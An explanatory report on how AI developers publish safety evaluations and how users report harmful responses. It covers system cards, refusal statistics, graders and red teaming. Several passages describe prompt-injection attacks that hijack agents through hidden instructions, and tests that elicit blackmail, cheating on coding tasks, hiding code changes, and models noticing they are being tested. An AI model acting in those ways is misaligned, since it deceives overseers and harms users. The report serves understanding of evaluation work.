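# How AI developers publish their safety tests and how users report harmful responses

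## What developers publish and what users can report

Companies that build AI models test them for harmful behaviour before release. They publish some of their methods and results in technical documents called system cards, on web pages and in research papers. After release, they give users ways to report responses that seem harmful.

On its Transparency Hub, a public website about its safety practices, Anthropic (2026) reports how it tested whether Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it released in October 2026, would help someone mislead voters. One test used 600 single messages based on patterns in real use. Half were harmful requests, such as requests for false information about how to vote, and half were legitimate questions about elections. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or about one in 300. The older Haiku 4.5 refused none,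 but Anthropic says the difference is within the margin of error. In a harder version of the test, another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 98% of those conversations on claude.ai, compared with 87% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic includes none of the 600 requests in this summary and refers readers to the system card for its complete published results.

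A user report starts from a single response that troubled the person who read it. If ChatGPT gives someone dangerous advice, that person can tap the thumbs-down icon under the message, tap "Select an issue", choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts, according to the help page of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. The election figures, by contrast, summarise hundreds of requests that Anthropic assembled in advance.

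The developer designed, ran and wrote up the test behind the election result, so outsiders have to judge how much it can establish. User reports include only the responses that people notice and choose to send in, which may limit how much a developer can learn from them about its model.

### Tests, graders and filters

A safety evaluation is a defined test of whether a model does something harmful or could help someone do so. The election test measures how the model responds to a user's request. Other evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model knows enough to help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. When a test measures refusals, developers often include legitimate requests alongside the harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

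According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations prompted a model as though a user were asking it a question. Developers now also test models as agents, which take actions on a computer as well as answering questions. Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 control of a computer in a closed environment and assigned it 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. The model refused 82.6% of them, a considerably less reassuring result than it achieved in election testing.

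Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An evaluation usually runs a fixed set of prompts so that developers can compare scores across models, while a red team looks for failures that nobody has yet written a test for. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things, on topics of the workers' choosing. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible responses, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' judgement. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so the collection reflects the ingenuity of a fairly small group.

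The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response passed a test. Ganguli's crowdworkers rated their own success, and a model trained on their choices also scored the responses. For the evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), automated classifiers and human analysts judged whether the text contained unwanted content. Anthropic uses a second Claude model to grade its test of political even-handedness.

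A classifier is an automated filter that detects harmful requests or responses without any user reporting them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to recognise particular violations, and that several can run at once during a conversation. As the GPT-4 example shows, the same kind of program can also serve as a grader, and researchers use the word "classifier" for both. Readers of test scores need to know whether the filters were running. Anthropic ran the computer-control test on the model alone, without the extra safeguards in its products, so the 82.6% may understate how often a real customer would be stopped.

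A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report the tests it ran, their results and the safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. OpenAI explained in a footnote to GPT-4's card that it used the word "system" because the analysis covered use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model.

### The documents and their readers

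A single test can turn up in several places, written for different people. Anthropic maintains all of the following:

- A system card sets out the tests on a new model and their results in detail, for researchers, customers and officials who want to examine the evidence.
- A summary page, such as the hub's entry on Haiku 5.5, condenses the card for people who will not read it.
- A risk report gives the developer's judgement of how dangerous its systems are and whether to go on developing and deploying them, for its board, outside reviewers and the public.
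- A safety framework states in advance what the developer will do as its models grow more capable, as a guide for its own staff and a yardstick for outsiders.
- A research paper explains a method or a finding so that other researchers can criticise it and build on it.
- A code or data release hands over the test itself, for researchers and rival developers who want to run it.

For example, Anthropic reports on its summary page that Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, scored 97.9% for political even-handedness through the company's programming interface for developers, against 86.2% for Sonnet 5. The test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides. Anthropic has released the test as open source, so outsiders can repeat it.

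In the summary's discussion of weapons, Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as having reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. This threshold, CB-1, applies once a model could give a person with only basic technical training substantial help in making chemical or biological weapons that already exist. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

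Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for its estimate of the chance that a model acts in ways the company did not intend. The report raised that estimate from very low to low after incidents during cybersecurity testing. The estimate is a judgement that does not appear in the scores on the summary page, so a reader who wants to dispute it has to start from the report.

Developers name these documents inconsistently. OpenAI also published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) as a research paper that lists its red teamers by name. Anthropic titles its summary page "Model Report", a term that can mean a system card elsewhere.

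### Ratings, user reports and detections

A rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response. It may have nothing to do with safety, because the user may have found the answer wrong or too long. A user report is a notice to the developer that a response is harmful. Users can send one from inside the product, by form or by email.

People confuse ratings with safety reports because both often start from the same button. In ChatGPT, a thumbs-down becomes a safety report only if the user also picks the safety category. Anthropic told users in an earlier help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, to report harmful content by selecting the thumbs-down button. In a more recent page, *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, it asks people to email safety issues with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. Its usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Reporting Mechanism for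 Harmful Outputs*, offers both routes. Developers therefore can't measure reports of harm by counting thumbs-downs. Some users who meant to report a danger may also have left only a low rating.

When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the related conversation, according to the Claude.ai terms excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Feedback License Grant*. Anthropic explains in *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* that owners of these Claude plans can switch ratings off for their members. Those members would then presumably have to report harmful responses by email or web form.

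Classifiers detect suspected misuse by users. If someone asks Claude to write malware, for example, a classifier flags the request, and Anthropic may warn the person or close the account. Nobody has complained about a response in this case, and the model may well have refused. In its European report, Anthropic separates "proactive detection systems" from "reactive user reporting mechanisms".

The large safety figures that Anthropic publishes every half-year concern enforcement against users. The company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, the first period for which it gave numbers (Anthropic, 2025). It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2026). It overturned 42,000 bans in that period, equal to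 about 11% of the appeals, up from about 3% in the previous half-year.

The jump in bans is not a measure of dangerous use. In August 2025, Anthropic attributed the bans to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, it was also citing its terms of service and its policy on the countries where people may use Claude. It does not break the total down by reason or state alongside these figures how many people reported a harmful response from Claude.

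### From model cards to transparency hubs

The proposal behind today's system cards grew partly out of complaints from people whom software had failed. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, observed that biases in commercial systems were discovered only after release, when affected users reported their experiences. One of their examples was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose face was not detected by commercial face recognition software. She and other researchers later showed that the software made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

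*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Mitchell and colleagues presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, the data used to evaluate it and its results for different groups of people. This record, called a model card, would also tell readers where to send questions or comments. The format spread, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzes some 32,000 model cards.

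Large-scale red teaming of language models reached the research literature in 2022. Until then, researchers had mostly relied on people to write test cases by hand, which was slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, published that February, used one language model to write the test questions and a classifier to grade the replies. This method uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies from a single chatbot. Later that year, Ganguli and colleagues used human attackers and found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types they tried showed no such trend. They also released the attacks as a dataset.

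OpenAI was already using the term "system card" by then. It began showing its image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group in April 2022, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and the later *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to a system card from that preview. Early users flagged outputs during the preview, OpenAI wrote in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

For GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts and described their work in the system card. It acknowledged that the experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that it had chosen the printed examples to illustrate particular problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's architecture, computing power and training data, so readers could learn more about how GPT-4 misbehaved in tests than about how OpenAI had built it. Mitchell and colleagues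 had already conceded in their template that developers might be unable to describe training data.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. On 27 February 2025 it launched the Transparency Hub, partly to meet the overlapping documentation requirements of several voluntary commitments in one place (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May 2025. According to *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), the hub's tests covered harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), false statements and the model's handling of conflicting instructions. Quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI explained that system cards give safety metrics at launch and the hub lets it continue sharing them afterwards.

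Anthropic now publishes a card or an addendum with each new model family, a Risk Report every three to six months, and enforcement figures twice a year. In September and October 2026 it released three models, each with its own system card. System cards have long exceeded the two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. A reader of the summary page has to turn to Section 6.3.2.4 of the card to find the test of whether Sonnet 5.5 mentions hidden changes to its code when it summarises its work.

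## How a safety test becomes a result in a system card

A percentage in a system card results from a series of choices. The developer decides which harm to test for, writes the test items, picks a version of the model and its safeguards, sets the conditions, grades the responses and compares the score with earlier ones. It then makes a decision and writes a sentence for the public. Any of these choices can change the percentage, and developers disclose some much more fully than others.

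### The harm and the test items

Most tests start from a rule or threshold that the developer has already published, so readers can usually find out what a test is for. Anthropic's election test follows its usage policy, and its weapons tests follow the capability thresholds in its safety framework. Anthropic (2026) defines the higher of two weapons thresholds, CB-2, in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are one model with lighter and heavier safeguards. A model reaches CB-2 when it can replace the few specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

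Developers show less of the test items themselves, commonly giving the number of items, the topics and a few examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes three sample prompts in its section on harmful requests. One asks how to write ransomware that can spread through a company's network. Anthropic ran tens of thousands of prompts on each model, in several languages, and describes them as simple requests that clearly break its rules. Opus 4 gave a harmless response 98.43% of the time. The samples make that score easier to interpret because they show how blunt the requests were. Anthropic found that the failures generally came from requests with a subtler harmful purpose, so a set of only subtle requests would presumably have produced a lower score.

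A test run as a conversation has no fixed list of messages to publish. In the longer election conversations, the AI model that plays the user follows instructions from Anthropic's policy experts and writes its messages as it goes. The result therefore depends partly on how persistent and inventive the simulated user is.

### The model version, the safeguards and the settings

Developers test many versions of a model before they release one. Anthropic saves snapshots of the model during training and tests them. It also tests "helpful-only" versions that lack the training to refuse harmful requests, which gives an idea of what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. For Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic compiled the dangerous-capability scores of every snapshot into an internal report for its chief executive, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. The public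 card gives results for the final model unless it states otherwise, so its readers see a narrower range of scores than the people who oversaw the release did.

Safeguards can change a score even when the model stays the same. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts on Opus 4 with its new filters, the filters blocked every harmful response, and the overall score rose from 98.43% to 98.76%. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Anthropic ran its main test of harmful requests on Haiku 5.5 with a near-final version of claude.ai's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives there) but without other protections, such as real-time monitoring. Haiku 5.5 responded harmlessly 99.71% of the time in this setup, which differs from both the model alone and the finished product.

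Anthropic turned off all the cybersecurity safeguards to test how well Haiku 5.5 could attack software, because a filter that blocked the attempts would hide what the model can do. The model ran code of its own choosing in four of 410 attempts on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, another pair that shares one underlying model, identifies in each section which of the two Anthropic tested.

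Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and settings that a tester uses to draw out a model's full ability. One such setting is how long the model reasons. Opus 4 gave harmful responses to about 2.1% of harmful requests in its standard mode and 1.1% when it reasoned at length first. Results also depend on the number of tries, since counting only the first would give a lower attack success rate for the same model. On a test of hidden instructions, which attackers plant in emails or web pages to hijack an AI agent, Anthropic reports that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 tries was 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 83.2% for Haiku 4.5.

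Some methods of eliciting a model's capabilities are too expensive to repeat for every release. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons with automated tests alone, because the model is not among its most capable. For stronger models, it also runs tests with human experts and participants. System cards usually give broad settings like these, but repeating a test also requires the exact prompts and tools.

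### Grading and comparison

An automatic grader judged the Opus 4 responses against Anthropic's policies. Automatic grading makes it practical to test tens of thousands of responses, but the grader's mistakes start to matter when scores are very high. A score of 99.71% means the grader judged 29 of every 10,000 responses harmful. If it had missed another 29, the true failure rate would be double the published one. Developers generally disclose whether a person or a model did the grading, but that doesn't show how often the grader was wrong.

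The definition of a pass also affects the score. Haiku 5.5 passed a long election conversation only if every response was appropriate. Scoring each response separately would have given a higher percentage for the same conversations.

Anthropic mostly uses its own earlier models as the baseline for a new one. Its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, so the test conditions may differ, although Anthropic sometimes runs the tests itself. Some comparisons are also incomplete. The chart of attacks through hidden instructions has no results for three other developers' models on tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen. Haiku 5.5 had its weakest results on those tasks, where attackers succeeded within 15 tries 24.4% of the time.

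Sometimes a test score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Anthropic scored Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour across about 4,100 simulated sessions, including many in which a given behaviour was unlikely to come up. It advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models. A low score is not an estimate of how often users will encounter the behaviour.

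### The decision and the published sentence

Anthropic says that one team wrote up Opus 4's results on dangerous capabilities, another criticised the write-up, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The company had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3. Sonnet 4, which had improved less in the relevant areas, stayed at Level 2.

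Most results have smaller consequences. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt, which it says largely fixed the problem, and left the remaining work for the training of future models. Businesses that build their own products on Claude do not get that system prompt automatically, and for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic advises them to add their own safeguards.

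A test can also end without a conclusion. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but Anthropic raised them after a score that would otherwise have counted against the model. A reader might reasonably ask whether it would have raised them after a low score.

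Developers rarely give a pass mark for everyday safety tests. Anthropic gives none for the election test on its summary page, so readers cannot tell what score would have delayed the release.

Developers do not publish some results in full. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation in the Haiku 4.5 card of why it withheld the results of one test. The test used far-fetched scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Haiku 4.5's output often included remarks that the situation looked like a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

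### The election result: no failures in 300

Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests. This does not show that it always will, but it is easy to calculate how high its failure rate could plausibly be.

If the model responds unsafely to a fraction p of such requests, and each request is an independent trial, the chance of 300 safe responses in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 22% if p is 0.5%, and about 5% if p is 1%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score on this test therefore rules out true failure rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Here that is 3/300, or 1%.

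A rate of 1% would mean 1,000 unsafe responses per 100,000 harmful requests. Haiku 5.5 may well do far better than that, but 300 requests are too few to show it. The model got a perfect score in both of Anthropic's test settings, on claude.ai and through the programming interface (API) with no added instructions. Both runs used the same requests, so they do not count as 600 independent trials, which would have lowered the limit to 0.5%.

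The calculation also assumes that the 300 requests are a fair sample of what people ask. Anthropic says in an update on its election safeguards that it based the requests on how people talk to Claude about elections. That helps, but someone determined to get a harmful answer will not stop at one message. The longer conversations are a better guide to that person's chances, and Haiku 5.5 failed in 1% of them through the API and 2% on claude.ai.

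Haiku 5.5 refused one of the 300 legitimate requests, which gives the published rate of 0.33%. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%. Haiku 4.5 refused none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so Anthropic is right not to draw any conclusion from the difference.

### The coding result: 61 requests, 610 runs

Anthropic's test of harmful coding requests takes more care to interpret because the company ran each request ten times. Haiku 5.5 received 61 requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as requests to write malware, and refused in 84.3% of the 610 runs, or about 514. Sonnet 5.5 refused in 85.2%, or about 520 runs.

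How much these percentages could have varied by chance depends on how similar the ten runs of each request are. The usual formula for a 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is 0.843 here. If every run were independent, n would be 610 and the margin would be 2.9 percentage points. At the other extreme, if the model always responded to the same request in the same way, nine of the ten runs would add no information, so n would be 61 and the margin would be 9.1 points.

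Ten runs of each of the 61 requests are worth between 61 and 610 independent runs, depending on the correlation, ρ, between runs of the same request. This correlation is 0 when the runs are independent and 1 when they always agree, and the equivalent number of independent runs is 610/(1 + 9ρ).

| How alike the runs of a request are | Independent runs they are worth | Margin on Haiku 5.5's 84.3% | Margin on the gap with Sonnet 5.5 |
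|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 610 | ±2.9 points | ±4.0 points |
| Partly alike (ρ = 0.5) | 111 | ±6.8 points | ±9.5 points |
| Always the same (ρ = 1) | 61 | ±9.1 points | ±12.8 points |

Haiku 5.5's results must have varied between runs, because 84.3% of 61 requests is not a whole number. Sonnet 5.5's results could have been the same in every run, because its score of 85.2% matches 52 refusals out of 61.

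The gap between the two models is 0.9 points, much smaller than the margin in every row of the table. Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5's refusal rate as slightly below Sonnet 5.5's. That accurately describes the scores, but it does not establish that Sonnet 5.5 is the safer model for someone choosing between them. Both models received the same requests, so comparing them request by request could give a narrower margin than the table's, but that would require the results for each request.

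The evidence of improvement over Haiku 4.5 is much stronger. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the time, 17.7 points less than Haiku 5.5. That gap is larger than its margin of error, which is about 15 points even if repeated runs always gave the same result. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of 61 sensitive but permitted requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses, compared with 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, so its higher refusal rate did not come from refusing everything that looked like hacking.

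These margins account only for chance. The score might have changed by more than any of them if Anthropic had written a different kind of request. Anthropic did print margins beside its scores for harmful requests in the Opus 4 card, such as 98.43% ± 0.30 percentage points.

### Judging a model by a stronger one

For the most serious risks, Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with a more capable one. For example, Opus 5.5 did not cross the company's higher threshold for speeding up AI research. Haiku 5.5 is much less capable than Opus 5.5, so Anthropic concludes that it does not cross the threshold either. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic calls this relying on a bound inherited from a more capable model.

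The conclusion follows if the stronger model is below the threshold and the new model is weaker in the relevant ability. Repeating an expensive test would then add little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 rests partly on a comparison of this kind, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Fable 5. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so Anthropic had no stronger model to compare it with and assessed it against the threshold directly.

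A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at some tasks. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a biology test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2, because it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences and had trouble with longer, open-ended research. That reasoning is sensible, but it relies on direct evidence about Haiku 5.5, which the comparison with other models alone would not have supplied. The overall gap between models can also be narrow, as with Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which scored 167.93 and 169.12 on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

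When a developer relies on a stronger model's result to place a weaker model below a threshold, any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. Anthropic placed Haiku 5.5 below the CB-2 threshold partly on the basis of Mythos 5.1, but it describes its judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 as somewhat uncertain. This problem is less serious for Haiku 5.5 than for a model only slightly weaker than Mythos 5.1, because a much weaker model has a wider margin below the threshold.

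The argument works only for abilities, because a weaker model may be more or less willing to do harm than a stronger one. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of harmful computer tasks, while Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, refused 79.5%. Anthropic acknowledges that a less capable model can still act in unintended ways, and it assesses that risk separately.

### One model in three documents

The summary page presents a favourable selection of Haiku 5.5's results. Anthropic chose two topics for it, elections and the model's conduct as an agent, and Haiku 5.5 did well on both compared with Haiku 4.5. Help Net Security covered a wider set of results, including problems described in the full card but not on the summary page. Haiku 5.5 got worse at handling longer conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it through the API without a system prompt, and the company identified remaining weaknesses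 in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders.

The topics also vary by model. The summary for Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the one for Opus 5.5 covers eating disorders. On that topic, Opus 5.5 had a harmless response rate of 95.64% through the API, slightly below the 96.89% of Opus 5. Readers can't use the summaries to compare Haiku 5.5 with Opus 5.5 on eating disorders.

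Full cards contain more unfavorable results, along with much other material. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Its opening summary reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic ran most of the tests internally, but it also brought in outside evaluators and describes their contributions in the relevant sections.

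A Risk Report covers all of a company's models and their safeguards. Anthropic does not necessarily issue one with each release. Its policy requires it to publish a risk analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed, and it can do this in the system card. The Risk Report published on 14 August 2026 covers the period up to 15 July, so it contains no results for Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October. In the Haiku 5.5 summary, Anthropic refers to the report's estimate of the risk from unintended behaviour, which it had just raised, and judges that the new model's risk is also low.

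The wider scope lets a Risk Report include problems that no test of a single model would reveal. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over 11 months. Even a perfect test score for the filters would not have revealed that they were off. The report also describes an unreleased model, Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). Since system cards accompany releases, a model that stays inside the company may never get one.

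Risk Reports also have gaps. In an earlier edition, Anthropic lists an entire appendix as redacted. Outside reviewers can check some of the unpublished material. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reviewed the automated research section of the February 2026 report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

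The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these documents at first but changed his mind after finding that Anthropic had revealed a good deal of new and sometimes alarming information it did not have to disclose. His favourable view assumes that the company is not leaving out the worst of it. He also complains about having another 186 pages to read every few months.

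### Late and missing cards at other developers

Several well-known delays date from 2025, when companies were releasing models every few weeks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published its model card on 16 April. It had described the first release as experimental and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available, but people were already using the model. The card was six pages long and gave few details of the safety tests.

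OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. When asked about this, the company said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. Anthropic makes a similar argument about Haiku 5.5 to justify running fewer tests, but still publishes a card. The difference matters to users because models that are not at the frontier can also cause everyday harms, such as giving bad advice about self-harm. OpenAI had also been late with the card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It launched the tool on 2 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February.

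xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the model's card is dated 20 August, six weeks later. Researchers at rival companies criticised the release in the interval. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to examine until the card appeared.

Meta published a model card for Llama 4 when it released the model in April 2025. The card lists the areas in which Meta looked for severe risks, including chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, but it describes the testing in general terms and gives readers no scores to check for those areas.

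### How developers correct a card

Cards also contain mistakes, which can take months to correct. Anthropic lists its corrections in a changelog at the front of the document. The card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, gave wrong figures for a test of whether Claude cheats on coding tasks that have no honest solution. Anthropic published the right figures on 5 August, in an addendum to the card for a later model, Opus 4.1, but didn't correct the original card until 2 September. For those four weeks the two documents gave different figures, and someone who had downloaded the original card in May would have had no reason to check the addendum.

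The changelog entry names the test and refers readers to a footnote. A more convenient entry, in the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, gives both the old and new scores for a test of understanding images, 70.7% and 70.6%. Anthropic also changed a promise about "all future models" above a certain level of capability to one about "all future frontier models". It explains that the new wording matches its original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card, but the word "frontier" still narrows what a reader of the first version of the Opus 4.6 card would have expected.

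A system card may need revising even when every number in it was right on the day of release. Anthropic acknowledged in the changelog for Fable 5 that the card had described a change to the grading of one test, although the published scores came from runs made without that change. In June 2026 the company also rewrote several passages of the card because it had altered the safeguards.

Summary pages are harder to follow over time. Anthropic's shows the date 2 October 2026 above its entry on Haiku 5.5, but the company launched that model on 7 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. Anyone who cites a figure from such a page may want to save a copy and note the date they read it.

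## Releasing the tests themselves, and reasons to withhold them

A reader who doubts a score in a system card needs to see at least part of the test behind it. Developers release anything from a one-sentence description to a full package of prompts, grading instructions and code. They have good reasons for withholding some of this material, but their reasons for withholding the rest are weaker.

### Levels of release

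The table runs from the least a developer can release to the most.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can now do |
|---|---|
| A description of the test | Judge whether it concerns the right harm and, given the number of items, how much of the score could be luck |
| Sample items | Judge how hard and realistic the items are, and whether they call for recall or reasoning |
| All the prompts | Look for errors and slanted wording, and put the same requests to any other model |
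| The grading instructions | Apply the developer's definition of a pass, or ask people to apply it and see whether they agree |
| The code | Reproduce settings that the description leaves out, such as the exact cut-off for a pass |
| The raw results | Regrade the responses that the developer scored, and compare two models item by item |
| Access to the model tested | Generate new responses, change the conditions and see whether the result holds |

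Anyone can pay to use most commercial models without having seen a single item from the tests in their system cards. That access is narrower than the developer's, because outsiders usually can't use training snapshots or helpful-only versions, and they run into safeguards that the company's staff can switch off. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to run safety tests on other models. In one part of the study, OpenAI's systems refused the researchers' requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, and they had to leave GPT-5.6 out of that analysis.

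Describing a test is rarely enough, because small details can change its result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a virology test in OpenAI's card for its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, on a version of the test in which each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers of the card could not tell that this format might obscure an improvement.

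### The political even-handedness test

Anthropic has released more of its political even-handedness test than developers usually do. It had reported on political bias in each Claude model since February 2025, using a method that took a lot of manual work. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated version.

The 1,350 pairs of requests combine 150 topics in American politics with nine kinds of task, such as arguing for a position, writing a story or finding supporting research. The model answers the two opposing requests in each pair separately.

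A second model, the grader, then reads both answers. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader for the results it published in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description that accompanies the data, the grader decides whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It considers evidence and persuasiveness in arguments, and originality and quality of writing in stories.

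Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and the scoring program checks the probability the grader gives to "similarly helpful". If it is above 0.5, the pair passes. For example, if the grader gives that option 0.48, the first answer 0.40 and the second 0.12, the pair fails even though "similarly helpful" was the most likely choice. The model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

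Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, so about 81 pairs failed, but the percentage does not show which side got the worse answers. The score would have been the same whether all 81 favoured one party or they were evenly split. An outsider can rerun the released pairs and count how many failures favour each side.

Two answers could also be similar because both are poor, so the test measures refusals separately. It also measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views. The three measures can move in different directions. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 was more even-handed than Sonnet 5 through the API but acknowledged opposing views slightly less often (41.4% of answers, compared with 45.7%).

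Anthropic has published the requests, the list of topics and the instructions to the grader under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Another laboratory can test its own model, substitute another grader or rewrite the definition of fairness. It will probably not match Anthropic's figures exactly, because each run generates new answers, and Anthropic warns that results may vary by more than its stated confidence intervals. Some graders also do not provide their probabilities, so when Anthropic used GPT-5 as a grader, it had to rely on the option that GPT-5 chose.

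Differences in test set-up can distort comparisons between companies. In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic ran the Claude models with claude.ai's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Sonnet 5 later scored 95.7% with claude.ai's prompt and 86.2% without it, a larger gap than that between GPT-5 and either Claude model. Anthropic disclosed the difference in set-up, but the 2025 figures don't show that GPT-5 itself was less even-handed than Claude.

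### A Claude model as the grader

When a developer uses one of its models to grade the others, the grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. It may also apply the developer's idea of political balance. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to discuss politics in a particular way, so any blind spot in that training could affect both the answers and the grades.

The Claude grader gave Gemini and Grok slightly higher scores than it gave Claude, so crude favouritism does not seem to explain the results. Anthropic also had other models regrade a sample based on 250 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness in 92% of cases and with Opus 4.1 in 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time.

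Much of the 92% agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass and even graders that ignored the answers would often agree. Anthropic acknowledges this and reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, kappa is 0.55. With an observed agreement of 0.92, this implies a chance agreement of about 0.82, so the two graders achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance.

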